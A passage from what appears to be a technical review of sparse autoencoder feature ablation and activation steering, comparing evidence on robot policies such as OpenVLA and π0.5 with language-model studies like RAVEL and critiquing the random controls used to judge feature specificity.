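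In the π0.5 backbone, no ranking made much difference. Jin and colleagues suggest that a single edit's effect is diluted because the backbone influences movement only through the action expert's attention to it, which mixes information from many tokens. The backbone's features still matter, since ablating 16 randomly chosen active features at once at layer 0 cut success on LIBERO-Goal from 97.8% to 8.0%. The robot still moved sensibly but often did a different task from the same suite, which suggests that the edit had damaged its use of the instruction and left its ability to move largely intact.

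A second study of robot policies makes this explanation more convincing. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, gave π0.5 an empty instruction and measured how often it completed the intended task anyway. The success rates for the two experiments are:

| Suite | 16 backbone features ablated at layer 0 | Empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 8.0% | 5.8% |
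| LIBERO-Object | 53.3% | 31.6% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 66.7% | 55.0% |
| LIBERO-10 | 77.3% | 56.6% |

The suites come in the same order in both columns. Their difficulty can't explain this, because the unedited policy succeeded in at least 86% of attempts on each, and LIBERO-Goal was not the hardest. The two groups ran their experiments separately, so the sizes of the drops are not directly comparable, but we would expect the shared order if the 16-feature edit mainly disrupted the instruction.

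### Do random features break the action expert?

In Jin and colleagues' average results, ablating ranked features lowered performance by between 81.2 and 96.4 points, and ablating random features lowered it by between 0.7 and 23.4. This doesn't match their statement that ablating even random features collapses the behaviour of the action expert.

The averages don't show that the random picks fell into two groups. Jin and colleagues give a separate loss for each of the twelve picks, three at each of four layers. Five picks lowered success by 21 to 25 points, and the other seven changed it by about 2 points or less.

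The reason is probably how the averages were calculated. Each suite had its own SAE, so one "random feature" in the results is four features, one from each suite's dictionary. If one of the four stopped the robot completely and the other three had no effect, the average loss would be 96.4 ÷ 4, or about 24 points. Five such cases among 48 features would produce almost exactly the reported pattern. On this reading, most random features are harmless, but about one in ten collapses the policy as completely as a top-ranked feature does.

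The effect of ablating a random feature may also depend on how often that feature is active, since ablation does nothing while it is inactive. At layer 5 of the action expert, only about 150 of the 1,024 features were ever active. The SAE uses about 64 at a time, so those features were each active about 42% of the time on average. At layer 31 of OpenVLA, about 2,600 features were ever active, also with 64 at a time, so the average was only 2.4%. This difference may be why ablating random features did the most damage at the first site and none at the second. It can't be the only reason, because at layer 0 of the action expert the average was 15% and ablating random features did almost no harm. But the random control for OpenVLA is clearly a weaker edit than the ablations it is supposed to match.

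Using their own SAEs, Grant and colleagues found a similar difference between networks. They ablated features associated with particular concepts and counted how often success fell by at least 50 points. At most layers of π0.5's action expert, this happened for at least 40% of feature-task combinations. In three other policies, including a later variant of OpenVLA, the figure was under 10% at nearly every layer. The action expert's sensitivity is therefore not specific to one set of SAEs. Across the study, the share of concept-task combinations in which ablating one feature had no effect ranged from 28% to 92%, which Grant and colleagues attribute to several features carrying the same concept.

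### The same feature on another task

For the main test of specificity, Jin and colleagues took up to three recurring events from each task and found the feature with the highest score for each event. They ablated that feature on the task it came from (the target) and on another task drawn at random from the same suite. In OpenVLA this gave 118 events, with five attempts on each of the two tasks.

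The robot completed 64.1% of its attempts on the target tasks and 63.1% on the others. These rates are about 4 and 5 points below the 68.0% it completed without edits, so the ablations' average effect was too small to show clearly whether it was specific to the target tasks.

Success was lower on the target tasks than on the others in LIBERO-Spatial (by 1.3 points) and LIBERO-Goal (by 3.6 points), but higher in LIBERO-Object (by 4.7 points) and LIBERO-10 (by 4.0 points).

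Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Even with all four suites combined, giving 590 attempts on each side, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference would be plus or minus 5 to 6 points. The real uncertainty could be larger, because attempts that share a task and an ablated feature are not fully independent. If suppressing a typical feature lowered the success rate by 5 points on its own task and 1 point on others, a test of this size could easily miss the difference.

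An average can also hide a few highly specific features if others happen to do more damage on the second task. With five attempts per task, one success more or less changes a feature's score by 20 points, so the test can't identify which features, if any, are highly specific.

The choice of the second task matters even more. Two tasks in the same suite can be as similar as putting cream cheese in a basket and putting alphabet soup in it. A feature that only helps the gripper close would be equally important for both. The test can therefore detect a feature that serves one object or place, but not one that serves grasping alone. Detecting a grasping feature would require a comparison task without a grasp, or a separate score for each stage of the task.

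### Shared skill, mixed feature or fragile robot

Jin and colleagues interpret the equal losses as a sign that the features contribute to skills that many tasks need, such as reaching, grasping, carrying and releasing. This is plausible because the tasks share these steps. In OpenVLA, a few features also scored highly at many different events in several tasks.

That second observation is less helpful than it looks. A single feature's high scores often covered several stages, including approach, contact, transport and release. A feature specific to grasping should score highly at grasps in many tasks and much lower at other stages. A feature that responds at every stage could have one general function, such as marking the transition between movements. It could also be polysemantic, with one role in reaching and an unrelated one in letting go.

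Ablating a polysemantic feature can produce equal losses too, for example if the feature helps the robot to locate the cream cheese in one task and to open the gripper in another. In one recorded OpenVLA failure, the robot with an ablated feature did not find the cream cheese, grasp it or put it in the basket. Damage to the first step alone would be enough to cause all three failures, since a robot that can't find the cream cheese can't grasp it either, but the feature might also have been involved in all three steps.

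The third possibility is that the policy is fragile and would fail under any disturbance. The OpenVLA results are evidence against this, since suppressing random features did no harm and suppressing the strongest features had only a small effect. Fragility is much harder to dismiss in the action expert, where suppressing almost any ranked feature brought success close to zero, whatever the ranking measured. Jin and colleagues describe this as broad sensitivity, not as evidence that the features are tied to particular events.

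How the policy was trained may also make a feature's role hard to describe. Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of π0.5's action expert while it did one task, then inserted them at two layers while it was given the scene and instruction for another. Its movements were closer to those of the recorded task than to those of the requested one 99.6% of the time. On a real robot arm, the inserted activations produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts, and in 18 of 26 with the two tasks swapped. Random vectors of the same size did so in 0 of 25 and 1 of 23 attempts, respectively.

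They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the old position, where it picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed on empty air. The activations had encoded a path to a location, without any link to the object that used to be there.

An object and its usual place go together in the training data, so, as Grant and colleagues point out, steering one feature can't show which of the two it represents. An experimenter might find a feature that matters whenever the robot picks up the cream cheese and call it "cream cheese", when it actually brings the hand to one spot on the table. Editing it would then affect any task that uses that spot, and might not affect picking up cream cheese somewhere else.

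### Features tied to one demonstration

Some features in these policies may be specific to a few similar episodes rather than to a behaviour, which is less useful. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, sorted features into two types by their activity across many recordings, labelling a sample by hand and training a simple classifier to sort the rest. A *general* feature is active in many episodes, often in several short bursts, for example whenever the robot grasps something. A *memorised* feature tends to stay active for long stretches of a few very similar episodes. The large majority of features were memorised, although training on larger and more varied data produced more general ones.

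A feature that memorises one training demonstration could do very well in a test of target and off-target tasks, because it would be inactive on most other tasks and ablating it there would change nothing. But ablating it wouldn't give an experimenter control over grasping or any other single factor of behaviour, because the feature is tied to that demonstration's particular scene and sequence of movements.

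Swann and colleagues report that steering general features changes the robot's behaviour in ways that fit the features' meaning, across tasks and scenes. This is encouraging for controlling robots, but it makes it harder to change one behaviour alone. If a feature affects grasping in every scene, suppressing it to prevent one dangerous grasp will also affect all the safe ones.

### How errors compound

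A robot policy runs in a *closed loop*, meaning that its output affects its next input. If the robot moves its hand slightly too far, its view changes, and its next movement depends on that new view. A language model, by contrast, can usually continue with a sensible sentence after picking a slightly odd word.

Whether a small error matters depends on whether the policy corrects it. Let eₜ be the hand's distance from its proper path at step t, and suppose an edit adds an error δ at every step:

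eₜ₊₁ = g eₜ + δ

Here g is the number that multiplies the existing error at each step. If the edit adds 1 millimetre of error (δ) at each step and the policy corrects a fifth of the existing error each time, g is 0.8 and the total error never exceeds 5 millimetres. If the edit adds the same amount but the existing error grows by 5% each step, g is 1.05 and the hand is about 21 centimetres off after 50 steps.

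The equation also shows why the length of an edit matters. If the experimenter stops the edit after ten steps, almost none of the error remains by step 50 when g is 0.8, but the hand is still about 9 centimetres off when g is 1.05. Suppressing a feature only briefly around a grasp therefore tests its role in the grasp better than suppressing it for the whole attempt, which also disturbs every other stage. But a failure after a short edit may still come from an error that grew later. Jin and colleagues note that the effect of a one-step edit is hard to interpret because the outcome depends on many correct steps afterwards.

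In OpenVLA, a small error in an early layer can change which of the 256 levels a token selects. In the failed attempts where the SAE's output replaced the activation, the robot's movements typically shrank almost to zero. The arm then stopped, so the camera image stayed the same, and the policy kept producing the same tiny movements. The robot would appear to have lost all its skills, although the original error might have been small.

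Errors can grow inside the network as well. Jin and colleagues found that ablating 16 backbone features of π0.5 together did the most damage at layer 0 and almost none by layer 16. They suggest that an early edit has more layers after it to amplify its effects.

### The size and strength of an edit

To separate the effect of a feature's direction from that of the edit's size, Jin and colleagues steered OpenVLA with one feature at a coefficient of 150, the value Swann and colleagues had used, and separately with a random direction of the same length. Over 50 attempts in each condition, the success rate on LIBERO-Object fell to zero with the feature and was 52% with the random direction. In failed attempts, the feature made the arm move far from the task and slowly freeze there, whereas the random direction made it move erratically.

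The direction clearly made a difference, but both edits were large. The original activation had an average length of 97.6, and the added vector was about one and a half times as long. After the edit, the activation's cosine with the added direction was 0.84 in both conditions, nearly the figure that geometry gives for any direction that starts almost at right angles to the activation. At this strength, even a random direction makes up most of the new activation, which is why Jin and colleagues preferred ablation for their main tests. The comparison involved one feature and one random direction, so it can't show how features in general compare with other directions.

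Jin and colleagues tested weaker ablations by multiplying features in the action expert by factors between 0, which removes the feature, and 1, which leaves it unchanged. On LIBERO-10, success rose with the factor at every layer they tested, but most of the rise took place within a narrow range of factors, so the effect was largely all-or-nothing in practice.

Compounding could produce such a switch even if the feature's influence on each movement were gradual. As the edit gets stronger, g in the equation above might rise smoothly from 0.9 to 1.1. The final error would stay small until g passed 1, then grow quickly. A sudden collapse is therefore poor evidence that a feature has an all-or-nothing role.

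Strong edits are dangerous on a real robot for the same reason, so Jin and colleagues used only mild suppression when they tested π0.5 on a physical arm. The arm was told to approach either red or yellow poker-style chips, and they measured how close it came to the right pile. Suppressing features at layer 17 of the action expert increased that distance, and stronger suppression increased it more. The results at earlier layers were noisier. The distance doesn't show whether the robot confused the colours or just moved less accurately.

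They also tried to steer the robot towards one colour using directions associated with words such as "crimson" and "golden". The method came from Häon and colleagues, who had used it to change a robot's speed and how high it lifts things. With ten attempts per condition, the effects on colour were weak and overlapped with those of a random direction. Naming the colour in the instruction worked much better. A direction with a clear meaning in words can therefore still give little control over movement.

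Success rates can't show whether an edit has isolated one factor of a movement, such as lift height. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for finer measures of behaviour. An edit that leaves the robot able to finish its task would be more informative than one that makes its success rate collapse, because the robot's movements could still be compared with those it makes without the edit. The experimenter could then check whether the arm lifted the bowl higher without changing its speed, grip or route. If any of these changed, the edit would not have isolated lift height, even with a success rate of 100%.

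### The transistor that only one game needs

Even if the test had shown that each feature mattered only for its own task, it would not have settled what the features do. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed why in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles, and removed its transistors one at a time. After each removal, they checked whether the chip could still run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

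Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games. The chip's workings are fully known, and these transistors belong to small circuits with basic functions, such as adding two binary digits. Nobody designed the chip for a particular game. One game happens to depend on a circuit in a way that the other two don't, and a fourth game might depend on it as well. A researcher following the usual logic of ablation experiments might still call one of these the Donkey Kong transistor.

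The same could be true of a feature that only one of the forty LIBERO tasks needs. For example, the feature might help the wrist turn past a certain angle, and only the stove's knob might require that. The label "stove" would accurately describe the feature's role in the forty tasks, but suppressing it could also stop the robot from opening a jar.

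## Language models: which behaviours a feature edit changes and which it spares

An experimenter can ask a language model separate questions about the same thing and see which answers an edit changes, whereas a robot's success rate combines every stage of a task into one number.

### Scoring an edit on facts about cities

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL*, a benchmark of edits to facts, around this idea. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of its 3,552 cities has six attributes: country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. Huang and colleagues generally keep only the questions that the unedited model answers correctly, so a changed answer results from the edit.

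In a question about Paris, the edit gives the features that seem to encode the country the strengths they had in a sentence about Tokyo. Huang and colleagues chose this kind of swap because most other edits would set part of the activation to values that no input produces. In a swap, every feature gets a strength that the model computed, although combining Tokyo's country with everything else about Paris may still be unusual.

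The benchmark has two scores and takes their average:

Cause = share of questions about the target attribute that now get the second city's answer

Iso = share of questions about each other attribute that keep their original answer, averaged over those attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) ÷ 2

Suppose the target is the country, and the test also covers language and continent. After the swap, the model gives Japan as Paris's country, Japanese as its language and Europe as its continent. The country changed as intended, so Cause is 1. One of the other two answers did not change, so Iso is 0.5 and their average is 0.75.

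Over many pairs of cities, very different edits can get the same average. These figures are invented:

| Edit | Cause | Language kept | Continent kept | Iso | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Turns Paris into Tokyo completely | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Strong, but usually changes the language too | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Clean, but often fails to change the country | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

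The third edit would be useless to someone who needs the language to stay the same, but the fourth might be quite useful. Reporting only the average hides this difference.

### What sparse autoencoder features score

Huang and colleagues first ran the benchmark on Llama2-7B, an open language model from Meta. SAE features scored 48.6% on cities and other entities kept out of training and 46.8% on new wordings of the questions, both slightly less than an edit with no effect would get. The best method, which learned a set of directions from examples of what should and shouldn't change, scored 60.1% and 65.6%.

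Two choices probably worsened the sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) results. Huang and colleagues picked features with a classifier that predicted the attribute, so they selected features by how well they detect a country, and those may not be the features that control the model's answer. The edit also passed the activation through the SAE, so any reconstruction error could make the model's other answers wrong.

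Later tests select features by their effects. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of SAE tests, does this with a trained mask. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used this method on a standard SAE for Gemma-2-2B and reported a Cause score of 0.676 and a combined Cause and Iso average of 0.706, which implies an Iso score of about 0.74. A differently trained SAE in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scored 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Iso. In both cases, about a quarter of the answers that should have stayed the same changed.

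Chanin repeated the test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The standard deviation of the average was only 0.001, but that of Cause was 0.019, so Iso must have fallen by about as much as Cause rose. The mask seems to settle at a different point on the trade-off between the two each time, so checking Iso separately over several runs would help someone who wants an edit with few side effects.

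A stable score may still measure the wrong thing. Chanin could check several other SAE tests against artificial data with known features, but could not check RAVEL this way because it needs a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues got a score above 0.7 from a dictionary whose directions were partly random.

These scores also describe very large edits. For the country attribute, Hoang and colleagues obtained masks with 2,828, 3,654 and 12,900 features from three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features. Most of these features are inactive for any given city, so a single swap changes far fewer. But a RAVEL score of 0.7 is not evidence that there is a "country feature" an experimenter could edit alone.

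### Facts that change together

Some pairs of attributes are much harder to separate than others. Huang and colleagues found that edits could change a city's language without changing its continent, but country and language tended to change together, as did latitude and longitude. All five methods that learned from labelled examples had trouble with the same pairs, so the cause more likely lies in the model than in any one method.

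Training the edit to avoid side effects helped in some cases. When Huang and colleagues trained an edit solely to change the continent, it also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Adding a penalty for changes to other attributes greatly reduced this side effect but could not separate country from language.

Some of these changes may not be faults. If Paris were in Japan, it would be in Asia, and its people would probably speak Japanese. But RAVEL scores an edit that moves Paris to Japan higher if the model still places Paris in Europe, so a model that correctly infers the continent from the country loses points.

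Huang and colleagues found that changing the country also affected the language, and that changing the language also affected the country. This fits a shared representation better than a model that only infers language from country, because in such a model a change to the language should leave the country unchanged. But the model could also be inferring in both directions, since Japanese indicates Japan almost as reliably as Japan indicates Japanese.

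The difficulty may also depend on the model. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes RAVEL's country, continent and language questions, reports that methods can generally separate these three attributes, though less well in Llama-3.

### Features that several prompt tasks share

Hoang and colleagues compared the features involved in recalling facts learned during training, such as that Paris is in France, with those involved in tasks where the answer depends on the prompt. Besides the copying and labelling tasks, they used one in which the model applies a rule about made-up words and one in which it translates a word after seeing a few examples. For each task, they selected features that were active at the end of at least 90% of the prompts.

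Hoang and colleagues then ablated each selected set. Removing the nine labelling features of one SAE together cut accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine random features with similar activity cut it to 93.6%, on average over 20 random sets. Accuracy started at 100% because they used only examples that the model got right without the edit. Any disturbance could therefore only lower the score, so the random sets are needed for comparison.

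The large gap shows that the labelling task depends on these nine features far more than on other features that are about as active. It doesn't show how many of the nine matter, since one feature might account for nearly the whole drop or each might contribute a little. Hoang and colleagues don't claim that every feature in a set is necessary.

Four of these nine features are also among the five that Hoang and colleagues selected for copying. Removing those five cut copying accuracy to 65.1%, compared with 95.7% for random sets. The two tasks therefore depend on largely overlapping sets. In their main experiment, Hoang and colleagues tested each set only on its own task, so we don't know whether the shared features are responsible for either drop. Removing only those four features and measuring both tasks would help answer this.

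The amount of sharing also depends on the type of SAE. The highest overlap between any two tasks was 0.40 with the first type, for copying and labelling, 0.36 with the second, and 0.13 with the third. An experimenter who used only the third type might conclude that these tasks have little in common.

None of the features from the four prompt tasks appeared in the sets for changing a city's country. Chance can't explain this, because the country mask in the SAE with the largest sets covered about a fifth of the dictionary. If the 78 features for the made-up rules had been a random sample, about 15 of them would have been in the mask.

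But the selection methods themselves may have kept the sets apart. A feature that is equally strong for Paris and Tokyo is useless in a swap, because copying its strength changes nothing. There is therefore no reason for the mask to include features that are active on nearly every input, which are the ones the 90% rule selects. The two methods were also applied at different places in the prompt, one at the name of the city and the other at the last token. Hoang and colleagues caution that the result applies to the selected sets and doesn't show that the whole dictionary divides into two kinds of feature. Testing whether the nine labelling features matter for facts would require ablating them and asking the model where Paris is.

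### Stopping a model from writing French

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes a much narrower edit. Ablating one French-specific feature in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, suppressed the model's production of French but left its comprehension intact. The model also kept its general reasoning ability, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects.

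This edit is a counterexample to the claim that editing one feature always damages other abilities. It isolated producing French, which is itself quite broad and includes replying to a French speaker, translating a letter into French and writing a French poem. The edit could work very well for someone who wants a chatbot to stop replying in French, but it would fail for someone who wants to remove the model's knowledge of French, because the model could still summarise a French document in English.

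*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* emphasises this second interpretation. The edit changed the text the model tends to write without removing the information it had learned, although researchers often describe such edits as removing a capability.

The preserved MMLU score is weaker evidence of specificity than the other ability that survived, because MMLU's questions are in English. If the French feature is inactive on English text, ablating it can't change the score. Steering against the French direction would be a harder test.

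Comprehension is a better test because the model has to process French, and the feature may well be active while it does so. If the feature was active, the model can evidently understand French without it. This may be because much of what the model does to understand French isn't specific to French. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that models represent grammatical concepts in ways that very different languages share. A feature that responds only to French is unlikely to represent these shared concepts.

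The SAE may also have missed some of what the model uses to understand French. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models settle on an output language, points out that editing features cannot change the reconstruction error. An ability that survives an ablation may depend on information in that error, or on other features that the experimenter did not edit.

### Separating "China" from "capital city"

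To answer a question about the capital of China, a model has to combine a concept (China) with a relation (capital city). In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to edit each part without changing the other.

They ran Gemma-2-2B on such questions and recorded the five strongest features at every token in each layer. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their strengths across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They then dropped any feature active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text. They call the remaining small groups of linked features components.

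Before any edit, the model gave "Beijing" a 97% probability as the capital of China. When Deng and colleagues ablated the China component, the most likely answers became Madrid, Warsaw, Rome and Paris, all capitals of other countries. When they ablated the capital-city component instead, "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai" were among the most likely answers. These answers still related to China, but the model was much less certain about which kind of answer was required.

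They also tried to replace one component with another. Ablating the China component and amplifying the one for Nigeria made the model answer "English" when the question was about China's language. The table shows how often such replacements gave the intended answer, averaged over the questions in each task:

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
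| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs, such as into the past tense | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For the country facts, editing just the most influential feature of each component still produced the intended answer for a new concept or relation 83% of the time. These facts therefore separate well, though the study covered only ten countries and three kinds of fact.

The separation failed most clearly for verbs. Replacing the relation never worked for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense, although it worked 81% of the time for a verb's first letter. Some of the concept components also seem to have been misidentified. When Deng and colleagues tried to make the model give the past tense of "sink", it sometimes produced "sought" or "slid". These are past-tense forms of other verbs, so the "sink" component may have represented words that begin with s.

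Deng and colleagues suggest that relations such as "past tense" are too general for this method. A currency component can raise the probability of a small set of words, such as "yuan" and "naira", but every verb has a past tense, so no such set exists for that relation. The researchers think attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, may play a larger role in such general relations.

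Ablating the verb components also reduced accuracy on other questions the most. Deng and colleagues ablated components from one task and measured accuracy on all three. When they tested the same task, they left out questions that overlapped with the ablated concept and relation. Without ablation, the model answered every question correctly.

| Components ablated | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
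|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The way they built the components may explain part of this. For countries and translation, they kept only the features that appeared for a concept under every relation, or for a relation with every concept. For verbs, they used the full components from each prompt because these worked best for steering. The verb components could therefore have kept features with more general functions that were filtered out of the others. If so, the damage came from imprecise selection, and choosing the features more carefully might separate verbs better.

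### What makes an edit selective

The layer of an edit matters because a model builds up its answer in stages. Huang and colleagues tested their best edit for a city's country across the 32 layers of Llama2-7B. At layer 8, the edit often changed the country, but only half of the other answers about the city stayed the same. At layer 16, 80% did. A plausible reason is that the early layers mostly identify the city, and every answer about the city depends on that. Later layers may represent the country separately, so an edit there can change it without changing the other answers.

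Deng and colleagues found a similar order. Most of their country components began in the first layer, while the components for relations such as "capital city" were mostly in the last half or quarter of the network. Ablating a country component did little harm to other tasks, so an early edit doesn't always spread widely. But the edit does affect everything about that country. The China component is specific to China, but it would score badly on RAVEL because editing it changes the capital, currency and language together.

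The effect of an edit also depends on how many tasks need what the feature does, as it did for robot skills such as grasping. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this by ablating single features that kept appearing when Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 translated text. Translations were scored with chrF++, a 0 to 100 measure of how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with a reference. Ablating one feature at layer 12 lowered the score by 8 to 15 points in all four settings (English to Chinese, Chinese to English and two versions of Chinese to Japanese). Ablating many other features that recurred just as reliably changed it by less than one point. A feature's presence in several tasks is therefore weak evidence that any of them depends on it, which is another reason to be cautious about the overlaps that Hoang and colleagues found.

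The layer-12 feature may do something more basic that translation needs, so the large drop doesn't show that it is a translation feature. Amplifying it also made translations slightly worse, whereas amplifying a switch for translation should make them better. Only one feature in each model consistently improved translation when amplified and harmed it when ablated. We can't learn from translation scores alone what else depends on the layer-12 feature.

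Whether an edit appears to have side effects can depend on which other tasks are tested. When Deng and colleagues ablated their translation components, accuracy on country facts and verbs stayed at 100%, but accuracy on other translations fell to 83%. If they had tested only country facts and verbs, they would have found no side effects. For the French feature in Gemma 3, the closest comparisons would be writing in Spanish or Italian, or quoting the title of a French novel in an English sentence. These are more likely to reveal a side effect than an exam in English.

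## Random features and random directions as controls

Suppose an experimenter ablates a feature and the model's accuracy on a task falls from 90% to 60%. The task may depend on that feature, or any similar edit might lower accuracy as much. A *random control* tests this by making the same edit with a randomly chosen feature or direction. If accuracy falls to 60% again, the original drop is no evidence that the task depends on the chosen feature in particular.

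It is hard to decide when a control edit is equivalent to the edit being tested, because two edits can move the activation equally far and still disrupt the model's output to very different degrees. There are several kinds of control because each matches the tested edit in a different respect and so rules out a different alternative explanation.

### Random features

The simplest control is to ablate a random feature that is active on the test inputs. If this does no harm, we can rule out a bug in the editing code and conclude that the network can lose at least some active features harmlessly. But this ablation may differ greatly in size from the ablation of the target feature.

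As *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes, an ablation subtracts the feature's contribution at every token, so differences in strength and frequency add up over a text. Here are two invented features, with directions of length 1, in a text of 200 tokens:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens where it is active | 100 | 2 |
| Strength when active | 40 | 2 |
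| Distance the ablation moves each of those activations | 40 | 2 |
| Total distance over the text | 4,000 | 4 |

Both edits set a feature to zero, but the total for A is a thousand times larger. If the experimenter picked A because it was strong and drew B at random, we would expect ablating A to do more damage even if neither feature had anything to do with the task.

A better control uses random features similar to the target feature in frequency and strength, as Hoang and colleagues did for their copying and labelling tasks. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, did this for features that respond to a single word and its variants. Ablating these features lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE that they tested. As a control, they ablated five random features of similar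 strength for each target feature, at the same positions in the text. The target features had a larger effect than the random ones, whether the features were weak or strong, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the difference.

The control features also came from the same SAE as the target. This matters because the effect of an ablation varied between SAEs, even on the same model. With one family of SAEs, the word recovered to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time.

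Comparing a feature with random features matched for edit size rules out edit size as an explanation, but a feature that many tasks share would still appear specific to the tested task. If a feature marks the end of a sentence and nearly every task depends on it, ablating it will do more damage than ablating matched random features on almost any task the experimenter chooses.

### Random directions

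In steering, an experimenter can control for the size of the edit by also steering with a random direction scaled to the same length. This tests whether any edit of that size would have had the same effect.

Beating random directions of equal length is an easy test for a steering direction to pass. In 4,096 dimensions, a push of length 10 along a random direction typically moves the activation only about 0.16 along the steering direction, or along almost any other direction the model uses. A direction that makes answers longer, or makes the model prefer the first option in a list, could therefore beat random directions on a test of politeness. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, note that researchers often call a direction specific to a concept because it passed this test, and they propose stricter comparisons.

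One of these is the *label-shuffled direction*. Researchers often build a steering direction from pairs of examples, such as a polite and a rude answer to the same question. They subtract one activation from the other in each pair and average the differences:

v = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) ÷ n

To shuffle the labels, researchers flip the sign of each difference with probability one half, take the average again and rescale it to the length of v, the original average. Because the texts and method are the same, this control tests whether any direction built from those texts would work. It doesn't rule out a confound correlated with the labels. If the polite answers were also longer, v would contain length as well as politeness, and shuffling would disrupt both.

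Shuffled directions can also stay close to the original direction. Suppose each difference has a part common to all pairs, which is the direction we want, and an equally long part specific to that pair. With 100 pairs, a typical shuffle flips the sign of 45 differences and leaves 55 unchanged, so a tenth of the common part remains. The specific parts also mostly cancel, leaving about a tenth of their usual length. Rescaling enlarges both, and the shuffled direction has a cosine of about 0.7 with the original. Using more pairs doesn't help, because both parts shrink at the same rate. If the shuffle flips 55 and leaves 45, the cosine is about −0.7. Luo and colleagues call this alignment leakage and find that it can be large in practice. A direction that does no better than its shuffled versions may therefore still depend on the labels.

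The last kind of control matches how much an edit disrupts the model on unrelated prompts. The experimenter adjusts the strength of a random direction until it changes the model's next-token predictions there as much as the steering direction does. The usual measure of change is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL:

KL = Σ p₀(t) ln(p₀(t) ÷ p(t))

Here p₀(t) is the probability of token t before the edit, p(t) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all tokens. The KL is zero if the edit changes nothing, and 0.51 if it changes the probabilities of two tokens from 50% each to 90% and 10%.

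This control matches the random direction to the steering direction on how much it disrupts unrelated prompts, so it rules out the explanation that the steering direction simply disrupts the model more. The kind of disruption can still differ. For example, the steering direction might do most of its damage to arithmetic while the random one does a little damage everywhere. Passing the test also doesn't show that side effects are small, because both directions could disrupt the model a lot.

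### Learned directions against three controls

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested all three direction controls on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The steering directions came from pairs of examples, not from an SAE, and covered seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (here, agreeing with whatever the user believes). Each test question offered two answers, and the gain was how far steering shifted probability towards the intended one.

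Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of questions, then tested them on new questions. The choice had to keep the model's loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks within a limit. Over 109 settings, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 14.4).

For each setting, Raj also drew 20 directions of each control type. Their average gains were close to zero, between −0.011 and 0.014 for every combination of model and control type. This is limited evidence that single control directions have little effect, because strong effects can cancel out in the average. A random direction is as likely as its exact opposite, and if one raises a probability by 0.1, the other will often lower it by about as much. Shuffled directions have the same symmetry.

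It is more informative to count how often the learned direction beat nearly all of its controls, which Raj defined as exceeding their 97.5th percentile. It did so in about 96% of settings against directions of equal length, 84% against directions matched for disruption and 72% against shuffled directions. For Llama 3.1, the figure for shuffled directions was only 53%. We would expect this lower success rate from alignment leakage, because some shuffled directions would point mostly along the original and shift the behaviour nearly as much. Raj treats these percentages as descriptive because 20 draws are few. A direction no better than its controls would still beat all 20 about once in 21 tries.

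Most of the learned directions had clear effects, but they also affected more than the intended behaviour. With losses on the three protected benchmarks limited to 3 percentage points, accuracy on GSM8K, an unprotected set of school maths problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. Each test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, also rose by 6.6% on Wikipedia text.

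In a separate experiment, Raj steered with each behaviour's direction and measured the other six behaviours. The average absolute shift was about 3.6 points at the most sensitive depth and between 0.6 and 1.6 points elsewhere. Pairs of directions with a positive cosine tended to shift each other's behaviours the same way, but the link was weak (rank correlation 0.29).

Raj reports the controls' effects on the target behaviours but not on maths, so we don't know whether random directions would have reduced maths performance as much.

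### A random direction that changed the stories

Random directions can also shift the behaviour being measured. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had the open model OLMo-3.1-32B write stories. They trained a linear probe to predict from the model's activations whether the next event would be social, meaning that it changes the relations between characters. They then steered along the probe's direction throughout each story, and another language model labelled the events without being told which condition each story came from.

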